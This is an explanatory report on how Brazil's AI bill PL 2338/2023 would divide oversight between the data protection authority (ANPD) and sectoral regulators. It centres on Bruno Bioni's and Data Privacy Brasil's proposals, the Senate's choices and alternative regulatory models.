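# Bruno Bioni on who should oversee AI in Brazil and the role of the data protection authority (ANPD)

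## The AI bill, the proposed system of regulators and Bioni's part in the debate

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence. It would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to people, prohibit some uses and impose extra duties on others. Anyone affected by a high-risk system would gain the right to receive an explanation, contest a decision and have a person review it. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not yet voted on it.

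Brazil already has federal regulators in many fields where companies and public bodies use AI, such as Anatel for telecommunications, Anvisa for health products and the Central Bank for banking. The Senate text would keep these bodies and join them in a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The federal data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the system. People disagree about whether the ANPD is the right body for this role and how much power it should have in it.

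Bruno Bioni, a lawyer with a doctorate from the University of São Paulo, has taken part in that dispute. He served on the commission of jurists that drafted the first version of the bill for the Senate. The present version would put the ANPD in charge, and he has held a seat on the CNPD, the council that advises it. He also co-founded and directs Data Privacy Brasil, a research, advocacy and teaching organisation that has proposed amendments on the ANPD's role.

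### From an unnamed authority to the ANPD

The commission worked for about a year under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced its draft as a bill in 2023. The idea of grading duties by risk was contested at the time. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) recall in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that much of the private sector wanted a law of principles only, while Data Privacy Brasil, for which they write, told the Senate that such a law would be ineffective. The outcome mattered for the choice of regulator because courts and existing agencies can apply general principles, but risk categories require a body that decides which systems belong in each category and checks that developers meet the duties attached.

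The jurists' draft of December 2022 provided for a "competent authority" to implement and enforce the law throughout the country, but left the federal executive to choose which body that would be.

In mid-2024, the Senate's temporary committee on AI dropped the plan for a centralised authority and adopted a system built on the existing sectoral regulators. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the committee's rapporteur, the member who prepares the text for the vote. According to Zanatta and Rielli, businesses in several industries had pressed for the sectoral approach because they did not want power concentrated in a new state agency.

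Bioni's published position was compatible with the change. In *Central Themes of AI Regulation* (2023), a Data Privacy Brasil study that Zanatta and Rielli quote, he and his co-authors wrote that a general law "creates space for sectoral regulation to flourish" on foundations common to all sectors. The passage concerns how a general law relates to sectoral ones and does not specify which body should set those foundations. The text the Senate approved in December 2024 gives that task to the ANPD by name.

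In the last weeks before the vote, Gomes made concessions to industry. The version he presented on 28 November lightened the duties for high-risk activities and, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, dropped several protections for workers. Data Privacy Brasil publicly objected to the weakening of the bill. Zanatta and Rielli also describe pressure, "possibly supported by the federal government", to loosen article 15, which lets the authorities add new uses to the high-risk category. The bill kept that power, without which future regulators could only apply a list fixed by Congress.

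The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill had received almost 200 amendments and that the committee passed it by a symbolic vote, in which individual votes are not counted, after the party groups reached an agreement. Data Privacy Brasil, as an organisation, welcomed the result and called on the Chamber to approve the law without setbacks.

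### The bill before the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the official record of its passage (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee of 33 members, plus one rotating seat, to report on it (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). He chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba who had handled the tax reform, as rapporteur, and Luísa Canziani became the committee's president. Congresso em Foco reported the appointments in May 2025 and explained that such committees usually have a term of about 40 plenary sessions, which the Chamber can extend.

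A year later the Chamber had still not voted. In June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because he wanted an agreement with the Senate first and Ribeiro's report was unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* and Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The Senate's agreement matters because, under the constitution, if the Chamber amends a bill that began in the Senate, the amendments go back to the Senate, which can accept or reject them. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

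The bill is still in the Chamber after the elections. *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026) listed it as under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) treated it as pending on 5 November. News coverage up to early December mentions neither a vote nor a finished report from the rapporteur.

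Supporters of regulation are suspicious of Deputy Ribeiro's intentions. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, described him on 27 November as the rapporteur of the AI bill and a defender of looser obligations for the sector. In the same article, Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accuses the deputy of emptying AI regulation of substance. The deputy has not yet presented a text, so the accusation cannot be checked against his plans for the SIA or the ANPD's place in it.

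On 3 December 2026, the Chamber approved a bill on competition in digital markets, which is separate from the AI bill. Brasil de Fato's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026) reports that, according to Prado, the bill would give more powers to Cade, the competition authority. It does not settle who supervises AI.

### How the Senate text divides the powers

The debate about the ANPD therefore centres on the Senate text, though the Chamber may still change it. Article 4 would define the SIA as a regulatory ecosystem whose members cooperate "without any hierarchical subordination link between them". The ANPD would coordinate agencies such as Anvisa and Anatel without being their superior. Any influence it had over them would have to come from specific powers in later articles.

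Article 45 lists the members. Besides the ANPD and the sectoral regulators there are two collective bodies:

- the Permanent Council for Regulatory Cooperation on AI (Cria), a forum for regulators and civil society that produces guidelines and that the ANPD coordinates;
- the Committee of Experts and Scientists on AI (Cecia), which gives technical and scientific guidance.

The ANPD is the only regulator named as a member of the SIA. The federal executive would decide by decree which other regulators belong to it. The article merely authorises the executive to establish the system, and the government has since put forward a separate bill on the matter.

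Under article 46, the ANPD issues the general rules, which bind every sector. It must collaborate with the other members of the SIA on rules about three subjects: what information organisations publish about their use of AI, how developers prepare an algorithmic impact assessment (an analysis of a system's effects on fundamental rights, with measures to reduce the harm), and how they report serious incidents. A separate item empowers the ANPD to issue general rules on AI in Brazil, without listing subjects or repeating the duty to collaborate. How far the ANPD could make rules alone depends on how one reads these two items together. The article also lets the ANPD make agreements with other regulators about who does what, receive anonymous complaints and, under the coordination of the executive, represent Brazil in international AI bodies.

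Article 47 makes the ANPD the residual regulator, with full power to write rules, supervise and punish in economic activities that have no regulator of their own. Under separate provisions for general-purpose AI systems, which can serve many sectors, the ANPD approves codes of conduct and decides with the rest of the SIA when developers may follow simplified duties.

Under article 48, the sectoral regulators keep their ordinary powers to regulate, supervise and sanction AI within the fields that the law already assigns to them. Each writes the specific rules for its field, including those for high-risk uses, but these must comply with the ANPD's general rules. The general rules therefore rank above the sectoral ones, although under the text none of the bodies ranks above another. If Anvisa issued a rule that departed from a general one, the ANPD could negotiate an agreement or raise the matter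 in Cria, but the articles on the SIA contain no procedure that would let the ANPD annul the rule.

Supervision is less clearly divided. Article 49 allows the ANPD to audit, or order an audit of, high-risk systems and any system that produces "relevant legal effects", meaning negative legal consequences for someone's fundamental rights and freedoms. It does not limit these audits to activities without a regulator. But the ANPD investigates suspected violations by high-risk systems together with the sectoral regulators, and article 51 also refers to joint investigations.

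Article 50 sets out penalties ranging from a warning to the suspension of a system, including a fine of up to 2% of a company's group revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation. The ANPD writes the procedure for investigations and the criteria for penalties, after public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis. It may also order preventive measures before a case ends if it has good reason to fear damage that would be hard to repair. The paragraph on these measures mentions no other regulator, so it is unclear whether the ANPD could order them when a sectoral regulator conducts the case.

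Most of the heavier duties depend on whether a system counts as high-risk. Article 14 contains an initial list of high-risk purposes and contexts, including hiring, medical diagnosis and border control. Under article 16, the sectoral regulators specify which uses in their markets fall within the list, and they receive the impact assessments. A developer who thinks its system is not high-risk petitions them. As coordinator, the ANPD issues general guidance on effects on fundamental rights and publishes the consolidated list. It mostly compiles what others have decided, but article 12 allows it to reclassify a system or require an impact assessment, in collaboration with the sectoral regulators and after hearing the company.

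### Two products under the Senate text

A program that marks suspected tumours on medical scans, for example, belongs to a field that Anvisa regulates. Article 14 treats applications that assist diagnosis as high-risk when they pose a significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. Anvisa would specify which diagnostic tools meet that description, and the developer could petition it for an exemption, for instance by arguing that the program only sorts files and does not influence the diagnosis.

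If the program is high-risk, its developer must follow rules from both the ANPD and Anvisa. The ANPD, in collaboration with Anvisa and the other regulators, determines how to prepare the impact assessment and how to report an incident. Anvisa writes the specific rules for diagnostic software and does most of the inspecting. The developer sends Anvisa the impact assessment and tells it of any serious incident, and Anvisa checks whether the required safeguards are in place. The ANPD may still audit the program, and the two may investigate it jointly. As the regulator of the field, Anvisa imposes any penalty under the AI law, following the ANPD's procedure and criteria.

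Medical scans are also personal data, and the bill leaves the ANPD's existing powers under the data protection law intact. A developer that mishandled patients' images could therefore answer to Anvisa for the AI system and to the ANPD for the data. Both could impose penalties, but Article 50 requires the authority setting a penalty to take into account any final administrative sanction already applied for the same unlawful act.

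A program that ranks job applicants for a chain of shops would be regulated differently. Screening candidates is on the high-risk list in article 14, so the developer must carry out an impact assessment here too. If recruitment has no sectoral regulator, the ANPD writes both the general and the specific rules, inspects the program and imposes the penalty. The drafting leaves a small gap because article 16 assigns the detailed lists, and article 42 the incident reports, only to sectoral authorities. The ANPD would have to rely on its full powers under article 47 to take over those tasks.

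The ANPD's remit would depend in part on a decree that the executive has yet to write, listing the members of the SIA. Recruitment, for example, could turn out to have a sectoral regulator. The bill defines sectoral authorities broadly, as federal executive bodies that regulate specific sectors of economic or governmental activity, and the Ministry of Labour might claim to be one. If the executive put the ministry on the list, part of the supervision of hiring software could pass from the ANPD to a government department.

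## The case for a strong ANPD at the centre

Under the Senate text, the ANPD would issue general rules to other regulators but could not overturn their decisions. In September 2025, Data Privacy Brasil sent amendments to the Chamber's special committee that would let the ANPD set limits on sectoral rules, revise other regulators' lists of high-risk systems and settle what the law means. Bioni has published little in his own name about who should coordinate AI oversight, and the texts he has signed are milder than the amendments.

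### Bioni's signed statements

In June 2023 Bioni described his first term on the CNPD in *Nota Pública do conselheiro Bruno Brioni [sic] sobre o CNPD 2021-2023* (2023). He had helped draft a statement in which the council supported turning the ANPD into an *autarquia*, a public body with its own legal personality, and called for more technical, administrative and financial independence. He therefore wanted a stronger data protection authority, but neither this account nor his programme for a second term, *Recondução ao CNPD 2024-2026* (2024), discusses AI oversight. The programme concerns data protection policy and the openness of the council's own meetings.

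On 6 July 2023 Bioni took part in an ANPD webinar on AI regulation and data protection, alongside Senator Gomes and Miriam Wimmer, a director of the ANPD. Data Privacy Brasil's notice of the event, *Webinar*, lists the speakers and links to a recording but does not report his remarks.

Paula Guedes, one of Bioni's colleagues, who researched AI regulation at Data Privacy Brasil, preferred a new authority created specifically for AI, according to a July 2023 article that the organisation republished as *AI in Brazil*. She accepted the ANPD as an alternative if the government first dealt with the agency's shortages of staff and money.

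Bioni stated his position most clearly in July 2025, in a newspaper article with Laura Schertel Mendes, who had worked with him on the commission of jurists, and Virgilio Almeida, a former federal secretary for information technology policy. In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) praised the Senate bill for its emphasis on the sectoral agencies, with the ANPD coordinating across sectors. They contrasted this with what they saw as a centralised model in the European Union, where the European Commission has an AI Office and Spain created a national agency for AI. They argued that Brazil's choice made use of existing regulators and would tend to lower costs over time.

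They also listed improvements that the Chamber should make, including a stronger role for Cade, the competition authority, within the SIA. The list did not include more power for the ANPD. Data Privacy Brasil took a similar position that summer in *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*, which described the SIA as a mechanism that strengthens the regulatory agencies and coordinates their work within their own fields.

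Two months after the newspaper article, the Chamber's committee received two submissions, both titled *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. Mendes, Bioni and four others wrote the shorter one (Mendes, 2025). It deals mainly with data sharing and would give the sectoral regulators extra tasks, such as regular audits of data standards to combat bias. It contains none of the clauses that would strengthen the ANPD.

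Those clauses are in the longer document, Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), which the organisation presents as the collective work of its researchers. The proposals are therefore the organisation's. The document lists Bioni as one of three directors, so he probably agrees with each proposal, though this is not certain. In November 2025, Palma's *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (2025), a legal opinion that Bioni and Data Privacy Brasil had commissioned, described a coordinator that mainly issues general rules.

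The difference in audience may partly explain the change of emphasis between July and September. In the newspaper, the three authors were defending the bill against the charge that it copied European law, and the bill's reliance on existing agencies helped their case. The submission was for parliamentary staff who could still correct the wording. Even so, a system in which sectoral regulators must wait for the ANPD's parameters is closer to the centralised model than the system Bioni praised in July.

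### The ANPD's arguments for its own role

The ANPD argued much of this case before Data Privacy Brasil did. Wimmer presented it to the Senate's temporary committee on 24 October 2023, in a hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

Wimmer began with the similarities between the AI bill and the data protection law, the LGPD. Both grade duties by risk, give people rights over automated decisions, and require impact assessments and incident reports. A regulator that already works with these tools would have less to learn. But she acknowledged that AI incidents may have nothing to do with personal data. A program that controls a city's water supply, for example, could fail and harm thousands of people without processing any personal data, and experience with the LGPD would help less in that case.

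Wimmer's second argument was that the ANPD already supervises the LGPD, which applies to every economic sector and almost all of the public administration. It deals daily with Anatel, the Central Bank and the regulators of health and education. She thought it a mistake to treat centralised and decentralised models as opposites, because no new body could replace the sectoral regulators' knowledge of their markets. Under the LGPD, the sectoral regulators keep their powers, while the ANPD gives the final administrative interpretation of the law and applies its penalties. She proposed the same arrangement for AI, with a permanent forum of regulators and a council through which society could take part. She believed a single source of guidance would reduce overlaps and conflicting interpretations. She added that the ANPD would need strengthening before it took on more work.

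In May 2024 the authority turned these arguments into draft law. It called itself the "most suitable" body to lead the system in ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024), citing its regulatory expertise and its mandate to protect a constitutional right that matters in both public and private life. The draft it was commenting on still left the choice of coordinator to the federal executive. The ANPD asked for three substantial powers:

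- to impose the penalties in the AI law, to the exclusion of other regulators;
- to have its powers over AI systems prevail over the related powers of other public bodies;
- to decide conclusively, within the administration, how to interpret the law.

It justified the power of interpretation partly on the grounds that citizens' rights should not change completely from one sector of the economy to another. This is probably the best argument for a coordinator with real authority. The bill gives people the same right to an explanation whether a program rejects them for a loan or for a job. If the Central Bank required the specific reasons for a refusal while another regulator accepted a general description of the software, the right would be much more useful to the loan applicant than to the job applicant.

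The ANPD was arguing to increase its own powers, and it did not compare itself with any other candidate. It did accept one restraint, a duty to hear from a sector's existing regulator before making rules for that sector.

On 18 June 2024 the Senate committee published a consolidated draft that named the ANPD as coordinator, as DataGuidance's *Brazil* reported. The text the Senate approved in December kept the ANPD as coordinator but contained none of the three powers.

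### The amendments of September 2025

Data Privacy Brasil adopted one of the ANPD's three requests, final authority over interpretation, and proposed several additional powers over the work of the sectoral regulators. The table compares its main amendments with the Senate text.

| Subject | Senate text | Data Privacy Brasil's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral rules | Sectoral regulators write specific rules that comply with the ANPD's general rules. | They may write specific rules only on the basis of parameters that the ANPD has already set. |
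| Inspections | The ANPD may investigate high-risk systems together with the sectoral regulators. | The ANPD has priority in opening inspections and may invite the sectoral regulators to take part. |
| High-risk lists | Sectoral regulators draw up the lists and the ANPD publishes them in consolidated form. | The ANPD may also revise their classifications, on its own initiative or on request. |
| Interpretation | No provision gives one body the last word. | The ANPD decides conclusively within the administration, including on its own powers and on cases the law does not cover. |
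| Impact assessments | The ANPD sets general criteria and sectoral regulators set criteria for their fields, in no fixed order. | The ANPD sets the general criteria first, and only then may sectoral regulators deal with specific aspects. |

Data Privacy Brasil's main reason for wanting a strong ANPD at the centre is legal certainty. It thinks the Senate text creates conflicts of competence between the ANPD and the sectoral regulators, and is likely to produce too many rules, some of them contradictory. The organisation wants the ANPD to have an explicit duty to keep the rules consistent. It cites no actual clash between Brazilian regulators, so its argument rests on how the text distributes powers.

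The organisation's reasoning is more specific on impact assessments, which authorities use to check whether a company has met its obligations. If each sector has to wait for its own regulator to define the method, enforcement will start late and at different times, so a company in one sector will have to comply while a company in another does not. A regulator that moves quickly may also have to rewrite its rules when the ANPD issues the general ones. This argument is about equal treatment of companies, whereas the ANPD's 2024 argument was about equal rights for citizens. The two are connected, since people in a sector without an assessment method have less protection in the meantime.

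The solution could delay regulation. Under the Senate text, Anvisa could regulate diagnostic software as soon as the law allowed and adjust its rules later if a general rule required it. Under the amendment, Anvisa would have to wait for the ANPD to set parameters. The draft gives the ANPD no deadline, so if it were slow, it could hold up every sector at once.

For impact assessments, the organisation reduces this risk by telling the ANPD to treat the general criteria as a priority and by writing a minimum method into the law. A developer would prepare the assessment, identify the risks, reduce them and then monitor the system. The record would have to include the likelihood of harm, the number of people who might suffer it, tests for discriminatory effects and any remaining risk. Companies could start from these provisions even if the ANPD were late, but rules on other subjects have no similar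 fallback.

The amendment also leaves unclear how far the ANPD would have to consult other regulators on general rules. It expands the list of subjects on which the ANPD must collaborate with the rest of the SIA, adding minimum requirements for transparency and procedures that give effect to people's rights, and makes the list open-ended. But a new item in article 49 lets the ANPD issue general regulations on the development and use of AI and does not mention collaboration. In 2024 the ANPD had offered to accept a duty to hear sectoral regulators, but the amendment does not include it.

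The provisions on inspections don't fit together well. The organisation keeps the Senate's clause on joint investigations and adds the ANPD's priority in opening cases. Its article 45 also allows regulators to investigate jointly when one of them asks and the others agree. "Priority" might mean that the ANPD can take over a case the Central Bank has already opened, for example about a credit-scoring program, or only that the ANPD goes first when both want to open one. The sectoral regulators also keep their power to impose penalties, so it is unclear who would decide on a fine after an inspection the ANPD had started.

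The clause on interpretation repeats the ANPD's wording of May 2024, which the authority had modelled on the LGPD. It applies only within the administration, so a company could still challenge the ANPD's interpretation in court. Among regulators, however, the ANPD would have the final say on the extent of its own powers, so a sectoral regulator that believed it had exceeded them would have to raise the objection with the ANPD itself.

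### The proposed checks

Data Privacy Brasil combined these powers with several requirements for consultation and openness. Before issuing any regulation, the ANPD would have to hold a public consultation and a public hearing and analyse the rule's likely effects. The ANPD had proposed the same wording in 2024 and follows similar procedures under the LGPD. The requirement would let people criticise a poorly reasoned rule before it took effect. But it covers regulations and norms, so the ANPD could apparently give a binding interpretation in a particular dispute without consulting anyone.

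The sectoral regulators would have to publish annual reports on their activities online in an accessible format. The Senate text already requires annual reports from the ANPD. The organisation expects the new reports to show how well each regulator writes and enforces its rules. That would help the ANPD and the public notice a regulator that was doing little, but the reports would not restrain the ANPD.

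One amendment would make Cade a named member of the SIA. The Senate text requires other regulators to pass on information relevant to competition law and lets Cade demand access to the data used to develop high-risk systems, but it does not list Cade as a member or explain how the data would reach it. Data Privacy Brasil argues that membership would make coordinated investigations easier and bring in expertise in many markets. Regulators in the SIA could also request remote access to training data when an investigation needed it, with protection for confidential information. This amendment is the closest to Bioni's own published position, since he and colleagues had asked for a stronger Cade in July. It would add another authority with an economy-wide remit to the system, without giving it power to block the ANPD's decisions.

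The changes to Cecia, the expert committee, are more extensive. The Senate text creates it in a single sentence and leaves the details to regulation. Under the amendment, it would advise on AI development rather than supervise it. Its members would come from government, the technical and scientific community, business and civil society, with regional, gender and racial diversity. It could hold hearings, carry out studies and send recommendations to the members of the SIA, who would consider them but not have to follow them. The ANPD would supply its budget, staff and permanent secretariat.

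The CNPD is one of the models for this committee, but Bioni's experience there suggests some caution. In a June 2023 note, he reported that the council had not met since the previous December. Only its president could call a meeting, and nobody had appointed one after the change of government. Bioni had also wanted the council's internal rules to guarantee open, broadcast meetings, but the council failed to secure this. The draft for Cecia calls for transparency and a balanced membership but does not settle who may convene the committee, so Cecia could be left idle as easily as the CNPD, even with a more plural membership.

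### Which regulator would prevail on a high-risk list

The amendments are hardest to reconcile on the classification of systems. Article 16 of the Senate text gives sectoral regulators a "prevailing" say on the technical and specific aspects of AI in their markets, including drawing up the high-risk lists. Data Privacy Brasil keeps this sentence but adds, a few lines above it, that the ANPD may revise the sectoral regulators' classifications.

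Suppose Anvisa lists a program that decides the order in which doctors look at medical scans. The developer asks the ANPD to remove it from the list, arguing that the program only sorts files. Anvisa replies that the wrong order can delay the diagnosis of a tumour. Both Anvisa and the ANPD could rely on the amended article.

Anvisa would point out that the sorting's likely effect on diagnosis is a technical question about a health product. If the ANPD could substitute its own answer, the word "prevailing" would have no effect. The bill also rules out any hierarchy among SIA members, and one of the system's stated aims is to reinforce the sectoral regulators' powers.

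The ANPD would reply that a power to revise a list is useless if the regulator that wrote it can ignore the revision. Another amendment, to article 48, requires sectoral regulators to send the ANPD their lists and describes them as open to revision. If the disagreement were about the meaning of article 16, the ANPD could use its final say on interpretation to settle it in its own favour.

Under this draft, the ANPD would probably win within the administration, mainly because of that last power. Anvisa would have little protection in the process, because the amendment guarantees a right of defence to the company whose system is under review but gives no equivalent right to the regulator whose decision the ANPD is revising. Anvisa's remaining argument would be that article 12, which deals with the reclassification of individual systems, still requires the ANPD to collaborate with it. The amendments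 leave that requirement in place. A court might accept this argument, or might treat the new power as a separate one that the ANPD can use alone.

The ANPD's power is less certain in the opposite case, where Anvisa has left the program off its list and a patients' group wants it included. The group would have to show that the power extends to omissions. The amendment refers to revising the sectoral authorities' classification of a list or system "as high-risk". On a narrow reading, the ANPD could review only what a regulator had put on the list, and not cases where a lenient regulator had left people unprotected. A broader reading, in which revising a list includes adding to it, would serve the organisation's purpose better.

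Both provisions would have a function if the ANPD reviewed only effects on fundamental rights and left technical findings to the sectoral regulator. The Senate text gives some support to this division, since it makes the ANPD responsible for general guidance on those effects. But the division would be hard to apply to the scan program, because the harm to the patient depends on how much the order of the scans affects the diagnosis, which is a technical question.

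## Sectoral regulators, a single new agency, or a coordinator with limited powers

Data Privacy Brasil asked for a stronger ANPD than the Senate had approved. Several senators and business groups wanted a weaker one that left more decisions to the sectoral regulators. Anatel offered to regulate AI itself, and others proposed a single agency for all AI. In the legal opinion that Bioni commissioned, Palma, an administrative law professor, defends a coordinator, but with narrower powers than Data Privacy Brasil had requested two months earlier.

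### Oversight led by the sectoral regulators

The main argument for sectoral oversight is expertise. Anvisa knows how hospitals use diagnostic software, and the Central Bank knows how lenders score borrowers. Both already have inspectors and procedures. If each also wrote the AI rules for its field, a hospital or a bank would deal with a regulator it already knew and would be less likely to face two sets of rules for the same system.

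Senator Mecias de Jesus tried to apply this reasoning to high-risk systems. His amendment would have had each sectoral regulator decide which systems were high-risk and how to regulate them, using its own regulatory impact analysis (a study of a rule's likely effects). Gomes rejected the amendment in *Complementação de Voto* (28 November 2024) because his revised text already gave the sectoral regulators a larger role.

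An amendment from Senator Mara Gabrilli, mostly about health, had more success. She wanted companies to report a serious incident only once, in the way their sectoral regulator required, and to register a high-risk system only once if the sector had its own database. Gomes accepted part of the amendment. He strengthened the sectoral regulators' role in incident reports and registration, and gave them precedence in regulating the preliminary assessment, in which a developer works out how risky its system is. He also made that assessment voluntary.

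Other senators objected to the ANPD's role as residual regulator. Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting it, arguing that the bill provided for the same power twice and concentrated too much of it in one body. Marcos Rogério also wanted to remove article 47, which creates the role. In a second *Complementação de Voto*, written before the committee's vote, Gomes accepted the first two amendments only in part. He replied that the provision filled a gap and did not overlap with anyone's powers, and the article stayed in the bill.

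The main weakness of a purely sectoral model is that it can leave some uses of AI without a regulator. Without article 47, a program that ranks job applicants might have no AI regulator, while the Central Bank would oversee one that ranks loan applicants. Palma adds that this gap would give politicians a reason to abolish a regulator, or reduce its powers, to free an industry from AI rules.

Employers also sought direct representation in the SIA, and Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed giving their national confederations three seats to bring in knowledge of the market. Gomes refused because the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent interest groups. He had also rejected a proposal from Senator Izalci Lucas to require an impact analysis before every ANPD rule, a safeguard that the ANPD and Data Privacy Brasil have supported.

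In February 2025, a business forum's agenda published by ABES (2025), the association of Brazilian software companies, called for the ANPD to act cautiously on AI before the bill became law. Citing the risk of overlapping rules, the forum wanted the ANPD to confine itself to personal data and to provisions of the data protection law that need its action to take effect. The request covers the period while Congress discusses the ANPD's role, so it does not reject the ANPD as coordinator.

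### Anatel's bid

In 2024, while the choice of coordinator was still open, Anatel presented itself as an alternative to the ANPD. The Rio Times reported that Congress was weighing the two agencies and that Anatel's head, Carlos Baigorri, said his agency was ready to regulate AI. Anatel's advantage was its experience regulating a large technical industry, while the ANPD's was its knowledge of data protection.

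Palma's opinion lends some support to Anatel's claim. She uses the agency as her example of a regulator with full institutional capacity to regulate AI, unlike bodies that are still building theirs. She also considers it Brazil's leading example of a regulator that reaches settlements in which companies make public-interest investments instead of paying fines.

But she is describing Anatel as a sectoral regulator. Its experience with telephone and internet companies would not by itself help it judge a diagnostic tool or a hiring program. As coordinator, Anatel would also have issued general rules to other regulators while regulating its own sector, so they might have doubted its neutrality. The Senate committee's draft of June 2024 chose the ANPD.

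### One agency for AI

In 2023, Paula Guedes, a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil, preferred a new authority for AI. Five law students at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a university and research institution, had made a longer argument for a single regulator in a June 2022 submission to the commission of jurists. In *A Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, Cintra, Sianavas and colleagues (2022) supported having one agency but not creating a new institution. They proposed turning the ANPD into a regulatory agency that would also cover AI.

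The students' argument begins with compensation for harm. Under Brazil's general liability rules, a victim must show that someone's conduct caused the damage, which is difficult when the company keeps its algorithm secret. The students cite a labour case in which Uber objected to an expert examination of its app's algorithm, saying that disclosure would violate its trade secrets. The courts rejected the objection, but the students thought the concern was real.

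Cintra and fellow students doubted that a statute could set in advance how much a company should disclose. They thought an agency could keep the information confidential and release what a particular case required. It could also set industry standards, review them regularly and investigate violations. They expected an agency independent of the executive, with staff from several disciplines, to keep up with the technology better than legislation alone.

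This is a good argument for giving a regulator technical staff and access to software, but it does not show that there should be only one regulator. Anvisa could also examine a diagnostic program in confidence. A single agency would be most useful for a product sold in many sectors, because the developer would consult one regulator and follow one interpretation of the law.

### Bioni's five questions

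Palma's opinion names Data Privacy Brasil and Bioni as the clients. They put five questions to her, which in simplified form were:

1. How should the bill divide powers between the ANPD and the sectoral regulators?
2. Which instruments would reduce overlapping regulation and encourage the regulators to cooperate?
3. Should Congress amend the law on regulatory agencies to reinforce the ANPD's coordinating role, as that law already does for competition, consumer and environmental bodies?
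4. What part should each regulator play in reclassifying systems by risk, and how can the law limit their discretion?
5. Does "residual regulator" exist as a legal concept, and does the role conflict with a power to set parameters that sectoral regulators must follow?

The last question repeats, almost word for word, a power that Data Privacy Brasil had proposed for the ANPD in September, so Bioni was asking an outside lawyer to examine an idea from his own organisation. His questions are based on the premise that the ANPD will coordinate the system, so he did not ask for a comparison with Anatel or a new agency.

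Palma says that nobody else collaborated on the opinion. Commissioning it does not commit Bioni to her answers, which are closer to the newspaper article he signed in July 2025 than to the September amendments.

### Why Palma rejects a "super agency"

Palma considers a single powerful regulator unworkable because AI has uses as different as monitoring dams, analysing clinical tests and controlling motorway traffic. She does not believe one agency could have the technical knowledge or the budget to regulate them all well. It would also be at considerable risk of capture, where the industry comes to control its regulator.

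She also argues that sectoral regulators are close enough to their markets to notice new uses of AI early and negotiate solutions with companies. In her view, they can add AI oversight to their existing work, whereas a new agency would first need legislation, a budget and public examinations to recruit staff.

The point about varied uses is the most convincing. The point about capture is weaker, because Palma gives no evidence for the risk and does not compare it with the risk in sectoral regulators. Those regulators' closeness to companies, which she values, could make them easier to capture. Industry would gain more from capturing a single agency, but that agency would also deal with many industries whose interests differ.

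She still thinks the system needs an authority dedicated to AI. Brazilian regulators already contradict one another, and several may claim the same case or all may say it is another regulator's job. A company may have to defend itself in several proceedings over the same facts. The coordinator would look for contradictions between rules, negotiate agreements among regulators and set minimum common rules for everyone. It would also regulate activities that have no regulator.

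This reasoning supports having a coordinator more than it supports choosing the ANPD. Palma accepts the bill's choice, but in her proposed text on the two advisory bodies, Cria and Cecia, she advises Congress to write "competent authority" instead of naming the ANPD, in case another body takes over later. A new agency like the one Guedes preferred could fit her model if it coordinated the sectoral regulators rather than replacing them.

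### Limits on the coordinator

Palma's main concern about the ANPD's powers is that the Senate text lets it issue general rules without defining the term. The ANPD could read it so broadly that it regulated matters belonging to Anvisa or the Central Bank. She would confine general rules to four kinds of matter:

- cases for which a law expressly provides;
- the exercise of the rights in the AI bill, so that people have the same minimum protection everywhere;
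- safeguards against systemic risks and in emergencies;
- the coordination of the SIA itself.

The ANPD would have to connect each rule to one of the four categories, but it could often do so because the first two are broad. The first includes powers granted elsewhere in the bill and in any future law. The second covers the right not to suffer discrimination, which could justify rules on lending, hiring and medical software.

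Palma keeps the principle that no member of the SIA ranks above another. General rules would still bind everyone, and she counts the ANPD's "general criteria" and "general normative guidance" among them, but what the bill calls "guidelines" would only be recommendations. Data Privacy Brasil would make sectoral regulators follow the guidelines too. Palma would also let those regulators write their own rules without waiting for the ANPD.

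Many clauses require the ANPD to act in collaboration with the sectoral regulators. Palma defines "collaboration" as any exchange between members of the SIA "without binding character", so the ANPD would listen to the others and then decide alone. Her definition helps the ANPD, as coordinator, against anyone who might argue that its decisions are invalid without the other regulators' consent. She reads the clauses on joint investigations differently, as requiring the agreement of all the regulators involved. Data Privacy Brasil's proposal to give the ANPD priority in opening inspections fits poorly with that reading.

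Palma would give the ANPD less power over penalties than the Senate did. She would either limit the ANPD's rules on procedure and criteria to its own cases or let every regulator write its own rules, because she thinks a uniform regime would violate the autonomy that the law gives regulatory agencies. The drawback is that two companies could receive different fines for the same violation because they work in different sectors.

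She defends flexibility in reclassifying systems. A system may acquire new uses after release, and regulators may learn more about its effects, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. To limit discretion, she would require a formal procedure and stated reasons, and a new classification would apply only from then on. A regulator and a company could also agree in advance when to review a classification. Her draft lets a company suspend a high-risk classification by appealing to the sectoral regulator. She leaves open how often regulators should hear the company before deciding, saying she lacks the technical knowledge to settle the point.

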